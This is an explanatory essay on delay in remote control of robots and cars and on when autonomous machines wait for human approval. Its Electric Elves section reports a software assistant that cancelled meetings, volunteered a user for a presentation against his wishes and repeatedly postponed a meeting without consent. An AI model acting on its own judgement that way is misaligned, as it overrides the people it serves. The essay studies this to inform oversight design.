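Remote drivers have shorter delays but less predictable surroundings. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (2025) summarises a simulator study by Brudnak in which a half-second delay reduced speed by 30 per cent and increased deviation from the path by 148 per cent. With a predictive display, drivers went 29 per cent faster than with the delay alone and deviated 35 per cent less. Compared with driving without a delay, they still reached only about 90 per cent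 of the speed and deviated about 60 per cent more.

In the 2025 study, 29 students drove through a simulated city with pedestrians, traffic lights and vehicles to overtake. Increasing the delay from 50 to 150 milliseconds did not significantly worsen their driving, so a predictive display had little to correct, and it did not improve their driving. The display also predicted only the motion of the driver's own car, assuming a constant velocity, so it could not show where a pedestrian would be.

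Prakash, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Reference-Pose Tracking for Delay-Robust Vehicle Teleoperation*, tested a real car over a public 5G network. The delay averaged 206 milliseconds, including 173 to get the picture to the driver. Four drivers steered through a corner, a double lane change and a slalom at 10 kilometres per hour. In one mode, the car carried out the delayed steering commands as they arrived. In another, a Smith predictor used a model of the car to show the driver where the car probably was at that moment.

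In a third mode, the driver's steering set a target position and heading for the car to reach. A controller on board then worked out the steering and speed. The distance to the target was:

*d* = *v*(0.8 + *T*)

Here *v* is the car's speed and *T* is the round-trip delay in seconds. At 10 kilometres per hour, the target is about 2.8 metres ahead of the car's position in the latest picture. The car travels 0.6 metres before it receives the target. This leaves 2.2 metres, or 0.8 seconds of driving, which is exactly how far ahead the onboard controller plans.

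The target method reduced the car's deviation from its path by up to 66 per cent compared with the other remote modes, whereas the Smith predictor brought no significant improvement over direct steering. Both used the same model of the car, so the main difference was whether they used it to inform the driver or to control the car. All four drivers used the target method last, so practice may have contributed to its advantage. Prakash and colleagues reply that practice did not noticeably help the Smith predictor, which the drivers used second. The result is preliminary because it comes from only four drivers at low speed, but it suggests that giving the car its own fast control loop can help more than improving what the driver sees.

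### Force feedback that stays stable

An operator cannot feel a jammed peg through a display. Force feedback would make this possible if engineers could prevent the instability that led Black to switch it off.

The instability arises because delay lets the loop give out more energy than the operator puts in. Suppose an operator presses a robot's finger 1 centimetre into a springy pad and then lets the pad push it back. With no delay, the operator feels an average force of 1 newton on the way in and on the way out, so puts in 10 millijoules and gets 10 back.

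With a delay, the force matches the finger's depth a moment earlier. On the way in, the finger was less deep then, so the force is too weak, perhaps 0.7 newtons on average. On the way out, it was deeper, so the force is too strong, perhaps 1.3 newtons. The operator puts in 7 millijoules and gets 13 back, and the motors supply the difference. If this happens on every swing and nothing absorbs the extra energy, the swings grow.

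Control engineers call a device passive if it cannot give out more energy than it has received and stored. Passive parts connected in the usual way form a passive system, which cannot make its own oscillations grow without limit. In 1989 Robert Anderson and Mark Spong showed that delay makes an ordinary force-feedback link non-passive. They designed a replacement that behaves like a lossless electrical transmission line. Niemeyer and Slotine developed the idea using "wave variables" in *Stable adaptive teleoperation* (1991).

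Instead of sending velocity or force separately, each side sends a combination of the two. The wave travelling from the operator to the robot is:

*u* = (*b*·*v* + *F*) / √(2*b*)

The wave travelling back is:

*w* = (*b*·*v* − *F*) / √(2*b*)

Here *v* is now the velocity of the handle or the robot, *F* is the force at that end, and *b* is a constant that the designer chooses. The robot's controller receives *u* and sets the robot's velocity and force to match it, so the robot slows down when it meets resistance. The controller then sends back *w*.

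Squaring the two waves shows why the link is passive:

*F*·*v* = ½*u*² − ½*w*²

The left side is the power entering the link at the operator's end. If the hand moves at 0.1 metres per second against a force of 2 newtons and *b* is 20, then *u* is about 0.63, *w* is zero, and both sides equal 0.2 watts. A constant delay delivers each wave late but unchanged, so the link can store energy in transit but cannot create any.

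The drawback is a worse feel. For slow movements, the equations imply that the handle feels as if it had an extra mass of *bT*/2 when the robot moves freely, where *T* is the round-trip delay. When the robot presses against a rigid wall, the wall feels like a spring of stiffness 2*b*/*T*. The table shows both effects when *b* is 20 newton-seconds per metre.

| Round-trip delay (seconds) | Extra mass the operator feels (kilograms) | Resistance after pushing 1 cm "into" a rigid wall (newtons) |
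|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 60 | 0.07 |

A larger *b* makes the wall feel firmer but makes free movement heavier. Penin and Matsumoto describe a 1993 comparison by Lawn and Hannaford in which operators took 50 per cent longer with passive controllers than with ordinary ones. The passive controllers performed too poorly to be tested with delays above 1 second.

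The guarantee also assumes a constant delay, whereas delays on the internet vary. Kosuge and colleagues proposed holding early messages until their delay reaches a chosen maximum, which should cover at least 95 per cent of messages. This keeps the delay steady but slows most messages down.

Direct force feedback remained useful at a delay of 6 to 7 seconds in a test on Japan's ETS-VII satellite, although many researchers had concluded that it was useless beyond about a second. *Ground–Space Bilateral Teleoperation of ETS-VII Robot Arm by Direct Bilateral Coupling* (Imaida, Yokokohji and colleagues, 2004) describes the test, held on 22 November 1999, in which operators in Japan controlled the satellite's 2-metre arm through a joystick that returned real contact forces. The controller used damping instead of wave variables, but it too needed more damping as the delay grew, which made the joystick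 feel sticky.

The experimenters hid the camera pictures, but the operators still traced a curved slope, put an 18-millimetre peg into a hole with 0.4 millimetres of clearance, and slid a handle along a guide whose direction they didn't know beforehand. All three operators completed the sliding task with force feedback, but none completed it in the allotted time with only a graph of the forces.

The graph worked better for noticing when the peg hit the bottom of the hole. The operator reported the contact after 5 seconds when using the graph alone, but after 15 and 18 seconds in the two trials with force feedback. Imaida and colleagues attribute the slower reports to the soft coupling between the joystick and the arm. They do not claim that the method is practical at such delays. The arm could move at only 2 millimetres per second, and one operator did most of the trials.

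They also point out that most of the delay came from computer networks on the ground, and that engineers could reduce it to 1 or 2 seconds. A later German experiment, ROKVISS, avoided relay satellites by using a direct radio link to an arm on the International Space Station. Reintsema and colleagues report round trips of less than 20 milliseconds, but the link worked for only about 8 minutes at a time, while the station passed over the ground antenna.

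### Turning movements into commands

Teleprogramming, which Richard Paul's group at the University of Pennsylvania developed around 1990, also starts with a simulation. The operator controls the simulated robot by moving a small robot arm. When the simulated robot touches something, motors in the arm push back, so the operator can feel along the side of a simulated box and into its corner.

Software watches these movements and contacts and translates them into instructions. Paul, Funda and colleagues (1991), in *Model Based Teleoperation To Eliminate Feedback Delay*, give an example in which an operator brings the arm to a surface and slides it into a corner. In simplified form, the robot might receive:

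```
move down to height 0 mm, stopping at contact
press down with 5 newtons
slide right to 150 mm, stopping at contact
```

Each movement includes an expected contact, and the robot uses its force sensors to detect the actual contact. If the surface is slightly higher or lower than in the model, the robot can still stop in the right place. The operator only has to demonstrate the movement, rather than compose the instructions as users of Ferrell and Sheridan's command language do.

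The instructions contain no "if this happens, do that" branches because Paul's group thought it impossible to anticipate every error, especially since each correction could also go wrong. If something unexpected happens, the robot stops and sends back a record. The operator's display flashes and returns to the point where the robot got stuck. Before trying something else, the operator can also feel the robot's movements replayed through the control arm, according to the group's third report, *Model Based Teleoperation to Eliminate Feedback Delay* (Paul, Lindsay and colleagues, 1993).

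The software has to infer what the operator intends by a movement. To help, the group added "synthetic fixtures", gentle forces that pull the operator's hand towards a likely target, such as a line or a flat surface. An operator who wants to go there can relax and follow the pull, while one who wants to go elsewhere has to push harder, which makes the intention clear.

In the group's early tests, operators explored a box under a delay of about 3 seconds, and the system could run for up to 30 minutes at a time. Later work added an impact wrench and a winch. For cutting through a thermal blanket, the researchers gave the robot a more independent controller that requested help when its rules conflicted. Penin and Matsumoto report that in an experiment on following a box's outline, the main difficulties came from physical contact effects that the simulation had left out.

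### When the model is wrong

Suppose an operator on the ground wants to use a remote arm to lower a peg onto a plate 20 millimetres below it. The arm moves at 2 millimetres per second, and signals take 3 seconds each way. A loose piece of insulation has just slid over the plate, so the surface is 5 millimetres higher than the operator expects.

On a predictive display, the simulated peg reaches the plate after 10 seconds, and the operator stops. The real arm, which started 3 seconds late, touches the insulation at 10.5 seconds and keeps pushing down until 13 seconds to complete the last 5 millimetres of the commanded movement. The first sign of trouble reaches the ground at 13.5 seconds, after the arm has finished moving. A springy wrist that yields 1 millimetre per newton would limit the force to 5 newtons, but a stiff arm that yields 1 millimetre per 50 newtons would press with 250 newtons.

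With passive force feedback, the operator doesn't rely on a model that could be wrong, and keeps lowering the peg until they feel something. For 6 seconds after the peg touches the insulation, the arm still receives commands that the operator sent before feeling the contact. In that time, the operator's hand may have moved another 12 millimetres. With the values in the last row of the table, this movement produces a resistance of only about 0.08 newtons. The link remains stable, but the operator could easily miss the contact.

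With teleprogramming, the robot stops as soon as it detects contact with the insulation. If the command allows an error of 2 millimetres, the robot reports that the surface is too high. The operator loses at least the time of one round trip, along with any later steps already performed in the simulation. If the command allows 10 millimetres, the robot treats the insulation as the plate and starts sliding the peg across it. A wider tolerance reduces needless stops but makes this mistake more likely.

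An incomplete model caused problems when DLR operated the arm on the ETS-VII satellite in April 1999. Engineers had modelled how moving the arm would turn the free-floating satellite, but they had left out outside forces, which they expected to be negligible during short movements. The arm moved relative to the satellite as predicted, but the satellite also drifted, partly because of uneven gravity and partly because it was already turning slightly. According to DLR's *German Technology Experiment on ETS-VII*, the team could not determine the satellite's rotation during the experiment, and some manoeuvres partly failed.

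In another test on the same mission, the arm started a few centimetres and about 20 degrees away from where it should have been. Software on the ground compared markers in the camera image with their intended positions and calculated a correction, which people checked before sending. The arm reached its target after three corrections. The starting error did little harm because the arm's surroundings stayed still and new measurements could replace the old estimate.

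### From one loop to two

Predictive displays raise what Penin and Matsumoto call the "Roseborough dilemma". If the model is poor, the operator's commands may fail or make the robot press too hard. If it is nearly perfect, engineers could program the task to run automatically, without an operator. Penin and Matsumoto reply that no practical model is perfect, so a person remains useful, while the robot's sensors and a yielding wrist compensate for the remaining errors.

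That division of work changes the coupling. Hirzinger's (2015) slides on ROTEX show one control loop on board that uses real sensor data and another on the ground that uses simulated data, with updates to keep the model accurate. The operator is tightly coupled to the simulation, and the robot to its surroundings, but the operator and the robot are only loosely coupled to each other. Similarly, in Prakash's car, the driver supplies targets and the onboard controller steers.

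As the local model improves and the remote machine can correct more by itself, the operator and machine become more like Blaha's concurrent processes, two cycles that run in parallel and exchange corrections. Passive force feedback is the exception because it keeps the operator in contact with the real machine, but it becomes softer and heavier as the delay grows.

Updates still arrive late, so the robot has to handle whatever changes in the meantime. If a part drifts unpredictably at 1 millimetre per second and the round trip takes 6 seconds, the part can move 6 millimetres after it is measured and before a correction arrives. A gripper that can find the part within 10 millimetres of its expected position will probably catch it, but one that needs it within 2 millimetres has to track the part itself.

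## What it costs to wait for a person

A remote machine that corrects its own movements no longer needs a person to steer it, but it may still need one to make some decisions. A driverless car may request approval to go around a roadblock, and a coding agent may request permission to delete a file. Until somebody answers, the machine must either wait or decide by itself.

### When to stop waiting

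Suppose a machine could make a choice itself, but a person would probably choose better. Answers arrive at an average rate of *r* per minute, an answer is worth *D* more than the machine's own choice, and waiting costs *w* per minute. Waiting then pays while:

*r* × *D* > *w*

The left side is roughly the average gain from waiting another minute, and the right side is the loss from that minute of delay. If *D* is 10 and an answer takes five minutes on average, *r* is 0.2 and *r* × *D* is 2. The machine should wait if *w* is below 2 and act at once if it is above 2.

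If all three values stay constant, the rule never sets a deadline. With a constant *r*, an answer is as likely to come in the next minute after an hour of silence as it was in the first minute. The machine cannot recover what it lost in that hour, so it faces the same choice as before and should decide the same way.

The machine needs a deadline when one of the values changes. Suppose the waiting cost starts at zero and rises by 0.5 every minute, as it might for a car holding up a growing line of traffic. The machine should stop waiting after 4 minutes, when the cost reaches 2. There is a 55 per cent chance that the person will answer by then. On average, waiting up to 4 minutes is worth 3.1 more than acting at once, while waiting indefinitely is worth 2.5 less.

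Silence may also mean that nobody is there. If the probability that the person has gone home starts at one half, each silent minute raises it and lowers the expected rate of answers. With a constant waiting cost of 0.5 and the other numbers as before, the machine should give up after about 5.5 minutes.

### The office assistant that kept people waiting

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe what happened when an office at the University of Southern California relied on software that had to make this choice. Their system, Electric Elves, gave each researcher an assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and offered its user as a speaker. If a user seemed to be running late, Friday could ask them about it, postpone the meeting or tell colleagues that the user would not attend.

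The first version of Friday learned from users' past answers when to decide alone and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in the meeting room with no news. The developers then gave users five minutes to answer, and if they didn't, Friday decided for itself. This helped at first, but one user's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the user had not replied in time. Another Friday volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give.

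Friday also made mistakes when it acted without asking anyone. It cancelled a meeting with the division director after generalising too broadly from earlier examples. It pushed another meeting back by five minutes almost 50 times because its rule did not account for the annoyance to everyone else.

Scerri and colleagues concluded that the software should plan a whole sequence of steps, which they called a transfer-of-control strategy. They write H when the human has control and A when the software agent does. H(5)A means the agent gives the human five minutes to decide and then decides itself. A third symbol, 𝒟 (unrelated to the *D* in the waiting rule), stands for a change to the team's plans that allows more time for the decision. In H𝒟A, the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, and eventually decides alone.

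Postponing a meeting has a cost, but it reduces the cost of further waiting, because people who know about the delay can stay at their desks. In the earlier example, the waiting cost reached 2 after 4 minutes. If a postponement reset it to zero, the machine could wait up to another 4 minutes, which is worth 3.1 on average. The postponement is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 3.1. Scerri and colleagues found that in one version of their model, postponements help most when the chance of an answer is moderate. A user who answers quickly doesn't need the extra time, and one who hardly ever answers won't use it.

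The new Friday chose a strategy with a Markov decision process, which compares sequences of actions by their expected rewards when the results are uncertain. It considered the user's location, the time left and how often the meeting had already been moved, and allowed at most three postponements. Location mattered because users took an average of five minutes to answer a question on their office computer but an hour on a handheld device. They took about two days to decide whether to give a presentation.

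The table gives the value that the researchers' model assigned to four strategies. Higher is better.

| Situation | Act at once (A) | Ask and wait indefinitely (H) | Ask, then act (HA) | Ask, postpone, then act (H𝒟A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 14.6 | 7.7 |

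The enormous losses in the third column come from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so their exact size means little. The other columns show that asking first was worth much more than acting at once before a small meeting, but made no difference before a large one when the user was away.

Ten people used Electric Elves between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings moved or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of these changes itself. After the redesign, Friday never repeated the serious mistakes of the first version, and its remaining errors were mostly minor, such as asking a user a few minutes too early. Some users began arriving early in case Friday classed them as late and postponed the meeting.

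The users belonged to the research group that built the system, and nobody ran the old and new versions side by side. The evidence that a fixed time limit can fail is stronger than the evidence that this replacement is the best one. In a separate test on randomly generated teams, the best strategy transferred control more than once in about 70 per cent of cases. If the harm from waiting grew very slowly, the agent usually did best to hand the decision to the most capable member and wait. If it grew fast, the agent did best to give that member a brief chance and then take the decision back.

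Users could also set rules in advance that overrode the calculation. Some barred Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask in situations where they knew they would always answer. These rules are useful when users can predict their own behavior better than the software can.

### How many machines one person can serve

With Friday, each user mostly answered questions from one assistant. When one person answers questions from many machines, replying to one can delay the replies to all the others.

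The roboticists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich estimated how many machines one person can serve from each machine's neglect time (*NT*) and its interaction time (*IT*), which is how long a person needs to get it working acceptably again. The number of machines that one person can serve, or fan-out, is:

fan-out = *NT*/*IT* + 1

If a robot works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, one person can serve 10 robots. But this works only if the robots need help one at a time and the person switches between them instantly and takes no breaks. In their work on supervising several robots, Crandall and Cummings (2007) also assume that the robots' tasks are independent, which may not be true of a fleet of cars on the same streets.

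Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added two kinds of waiting to the formula. (UAVs are unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones.) A drone may wait in a queue while its operator helps another one, or it may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. If *WT* is the total of both waits, then:

fan-out = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1

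In the example above, adding 2 minutes of waiting to each minute of help reduces fan-out from 10 to 4. Cummings and Mitchell treat this number as an upper limit, because people can become overloaded before they reach it. Earlier studies they cite found that performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time.

In a test of the idea, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, but the operators had to change the plans when targets or threats changed. Three people used each of four kinds of decision support. The simplest was a table of times, and the most automated fired weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

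| Reason the drone waited | Average wait (seconds) |
|---|---|
| The operator was working out and sending a solution | 81.5 |
| The operator was helping another drone | 35.0 |
| The operator had not noticed the problem | 263.7 |

Including these waits reduced the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the decision support. Unnoticed problems accounted for most of the waiting. The reduction was 36 per cent even with the most automated version, because operators still overlooked some drones that needed a new plan.

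One kind of support, which warned operators about busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule, made matters worse. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones, and long queues built up late in the harder sessions. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only three people per version, but the experiment shows why a fan-out calculated from neglect time and interaction time alone can be far too high.

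A machine that detects when it is in difficulty and requests help can remove much of the longest wait in the table, because the operator no longer has to find the problem. The request may still have to wait in a queue.

### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, relies on such requests. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its remote assistants respond to requests from a car's software rather than watching the cars continuously. The software can use or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43.

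That may be plenty on an ordinary day. The cars provided over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each assistant on duty. If every ride produced one question and each took a minute to answer, the assistants would be busy 57 per cent of the time. The true figure could be much lower or higher, since the number of questions per ride is not public. None of the seven companies that US Senator Ed Markey asked about remote assistance disclosed how often assistants step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

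California legislators considered requiring one remote worker for every five cars, which would mean 600 workers if Waymo's whole fleet were in use. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) cites research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that five to seven automated vehicles is the best number for one person to supervise. People who supervised only three tended to mistake normal driving for a problem and intervene.

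But Bogg and Birrell studied people who watched vehicles continuously, while Waymo's assistants wait for questions. The libertarian Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that a fixed ratio ignores how many requests the cars make per hour, trip or mile. The objection is sound, but a company's average number of requests is also a poor guide to how many people it needs, because a shared problem can make hundreds of cars request help at once.

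### The night the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a human assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in already congested streets.

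For example, suppose a smaller centre has 10 assistants serving several hundred cars, and each request takes an assistant 2 minutes. Together they can answer 5 requests a minute. On a normal evening, 1.5 requests arrive each minute, so on average only three assistants are busy. If requests surge fivefold to 7.5 a minute, the queue grows by 2.5 requests every minute.

| Time since the surge began (minutes) | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request (minutes) |
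|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 5 |
| 30 | 75 | 15 |
| 60 | 150 | 30 |

If requests return to normal after an hour, the assistants need another 43 minutes to clear the queue. A threefold surge would have brought only 4.5 requests a minute, which they could just about handle. The centre therefore seems to have ample staff until demand passes a fairly sharp limit.

The example leaves out two opposing effects. A waiting car doesn't reach another signal and send another request, which slows the growth of the queue. But it may also block other cars, which then need help themselves. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that assistants may need to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Smith also warns that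 poor sorting and assignment of requests can cause "spiraling delays" beyond those caused by a staff shortage alone.

The waiting rule helps explain why a sensible precaution became harmful. If an answer is worth 10 and takes 30 minutes to arrive, waiting for it is worthwhile only if each minute of delay does less than about 0.33 in harm. On a crowded street, the harm from each additional minute was probably rising, while the answer often only confirmed what the car already planned to do. Waymo says it introduced these checks out of caution during its early operations, when it had fewer cars.

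Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation. One car can stop several times, so this is not a count of stalled cars, though some accounts reported it as about 1,500 of them. Fortune put Waymo's San Francisco fleet only in the hundreds.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

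People trying to report these cars also had to wait. Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management director, said staff had called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Mayor Daniel Lurie resorted to texting Waymo's chief executive about a car that was blocking a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

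### Fewer questions or a better place to wait

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. If this change eliminated two-thirds of the requests during the surge in the invented centre, 2.5 requests would arrive each minute and no lasting queue would form. The company also promised to revise its emergency procedures and train more emergency workers to deal with its cars. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports that the company told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had improved its ability to add staff in a crisis, but gave no details.

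Asking fewer questions works only if the cars are right to proceed without an answer. Waymo presumably has records of how often assistants changed a car's decision at a dark signal, which would be the best evidence of whether the checks were worthwhile. It published no such figures in its account of the outage.

Another approach is to make waiting less disruptive. A car that pulls over before asking for help accepts a small delay to avoid much greater disruption to others, much as Friday does when it postpones a meeting. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, may not deserve to be classed as highly automated. Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park when it suspended the service, but by then many streets were already jammed.

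Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He told Fortune that Waymo lacked the capacity to help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as they began having trouble. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), he said regulators should demand proof that the company could handle one. He also wanted Waymo to hold mock disaster drills with city officials, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

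Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the 2008 drone study, called for federal rules on remote operations and for backup operations in case of a catastrophic failure. She argued that the power cut was not too unusual to plan for, since California often loses power.

Waymo's software change addresses only part of Koopman's criticism. Information about power cuts should reduce questions about dark signals, but it won't help with a collapsed bridge or a flooded road. Suspending the service early would limit the queue whatever the cause, but passengers would lose their transport when they might badly need it.

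### Later disruptions and new rules

Waymo's later problems had different causes. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) reported that Waymo cars got stuck in holiday traffic on 4 July 2026 and ran out of battery, and having more assistants would not have recharged them.

*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that a storm flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November and that several robotaxis blocked traffic because they could not get through. This time Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. It suspended the service at around 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). This response was closer to what Koopman had recommended, but it did not keep every car out of the water.

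Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer emergency workers' calls about their cars within 30 seconds. Regulations adopted in April also let emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. The 30-second rule does not limit how long a car may wait for an assistant.

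Another law, SB 1246, passed in September 2026 and takes effect in July 2028. Legislators had dropped the proposed staffing ratio by the start of July 2026, and the bill at that stage required enough staff to respond immediately to all calls and incidents, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026).

Under the final version of the bill, as summarised in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), companies must have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of remote sessions that may run at once. If a failure affects the whole fleet, they must immediately tell local authorities where the cars are and, where appropriate, send technicians to cars that assistants cannot move remotely. They must also report technicians' response times every quarter. A company whose car blocks emergency workers for more than 30 minutes can face a penalty of up to $10,000,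 according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

The capacity requirement is rightly based on the busiest moment instead of the average. But a network that can carry 500 conversations is little help if only 70 people are available to hold them. To judge whether a company has enough assistants, regulators would also need to know how many requests its cars make in an emergency and how long each takes to answer.

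## What each side misses while the other works

A quick answer can still be wrong if the person has misread the machine's situation or the machine misreads the answer. Engineers say a person is "out of the loop" when that person lacks the current information or understanding to step in correctly. Blaha applies the phrase to machines too, and argues that if a machine counts as a teammate, it should share responsibility when it fails to inform its operator or anticipate what the operator will need.

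Blaha describes several ways this can go wrong. The person may misjudge what the machine is doing, or act before the machine's message arrives. The machine may miss a message from the person and continue with incomplete information. Its designers may have given it a poor model of the person, so it reasons correctly from false assumptions. The office assistant Friday came close to this last error when it took a user's silence as a reason to cancel a meeting.

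A machine can also lose track of a person it is supposed to obey. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its software to improve how its cars respond to police officers who direct traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. If the car lost sight of the officer, it could not have seen a new signal.

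### People who watch instead of deciding

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested what people miss while a machine works in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that recommends choices by applying stored rules. The experiment had five levels of control, from deciding without help to letting the program decide everything. Then the program failed, and people had to decide for themselves.

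Participants in Endsley and Kiris's study took longer to decide after using full automation than after working by hand. They still knew the basic facts but had a weaker grasp of what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from working out a choice to passively receiving one. If they are right, sending an operator more data will not fully solve the problem, because the operator also needs a reason to think about the data.

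Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this trade-off the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely when the automation selected actions rather than only analysing information.

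The National Academies' *Human-AI Team Interaction* (2022) makes a similar distinction. It predicts the fewest problems when AI helps people understand events, and the most when AI performs a whole function, from gathering data to acting. Intermediate levels of automation improve people's awareness, but usually not enough to make up for being out of the loop. Greater reliability can make this worse, because people overseeing a more reliable system are less likely to notice critical information or be able to take over.

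### Regaining control of a car

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found that people needed about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from an automated car. Drivers responded sooner in urgent situations and later when holding a phone or similar device.

People can take far longer to resume control when there is no emergency. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 people in a driving simulator that prompted them to take over from the automation. Drivers who had only been watching the road took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and reading beforehand added about a second and a half on average. At 70 miles per hour, a car would travel about 60 metres in the shortest time and 800 metres in the longest.

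Even these figures may understate the problem, because a driver can take hold of the wheel before understanding the traffic. A car that allows only the average takeover time will also give many drivers too little time.

Sometimes there is no time for a handover. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes the controls of a fighter aircraft when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The National Academies committee notes that people credit the system with saving several lives, but that it may make pilots complacent.

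### The limits of constant watching

Having the person watch throughout is an unreliable remedy, because people are also bad at this. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved in regular steps and report occasional double steps. They missed more of these after the first half hour.

Over-trust has a similar effect. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do two flight tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. People noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it varied. People who only had to watch the engines did much better, so the competing tasks were part of the problem.

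The National Academies committee expects human monitoring of AI to be poor for much the same reasons. People use the time that automation frees to do other things. They are also most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected and inconspicuous, which are often the events a supervisor is there to catch. Bogg and Birrell found that people with too little to do can also make the opposite mistake and intervene needlessly.

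An operator who is steering has to use each new picture, but one who is only watching can ignore it. There is therefore some evidence for tight coupling when the person is acting, but little for having someone watch a screen in case something goes wrong.

### The age of an answer

Even an attentive person judges a situation that has already changed. The age of the information behind an answer, when the answer reaches the machine, is:

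age = outward delay + human judgement + return delay

The outward delay is the time the picture takes to reach the person. If the outward and return delays are each 0.25 seconds and the person thinks for 3 seconds, the answer reaches the car 3.5 seconds after its cameras captured the picture. A car moving at 10 metres per second travels 35 metres in that time.

A remote driver makes small corrections continuously, and each takes much less thought. The table uses the same network for both jobs and gives the driver the 0.2-second reaction time that Sheridan and Ferrell assumed for remote manipulation.

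| | Remote driving | Remote advice |
|---|---|---|
| Network delay, both ways (seconds) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Human reaction or judgement (seconds) | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Age of the information (seconds) | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Distance travelled at 10 metres per second | 7 metres | 35 metres |
| Share of the age due to the network | 71% | 14% |

Halving the network delay would make the driver's information 36 per cent fresher but the adviser's only 7 per cent fresher. An adviser gains more from a clear question and a good view of the scene, which shorten the thinking. (A driver facing an unexpected hazard would also need more than 0.2 seconds, which would reduce the network's share.)

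If the assistant judges a still picture that the car sent with its question, a two-minute wait in the queue makes the information two minutes older. With live video, the wait adds nothing, because the picture is current when the assistant starts. The information's age is then only the time since they last looked at the relevant detail.

How quickly an answer goes out of date depends on the question. The answer to "Is this road closed?" may hold for hours, but the answer to "Is anyone about to cross?" may change within three seconds, even if the car is standing still, because a pedestrian can walk about 5 metres in 3.5 seconds.

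### What the robotaxi companies disclosed

Senator Edward J. Markey's questions to seven driverless-vehicle companies in February 2026 covered these delays. His office, not a Senate committee, ran the inquiry and published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. A dash means the report gives no figure.

| Company | Usual one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
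| Aurora | – | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Motional | 300 to the assistant, 80 back | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
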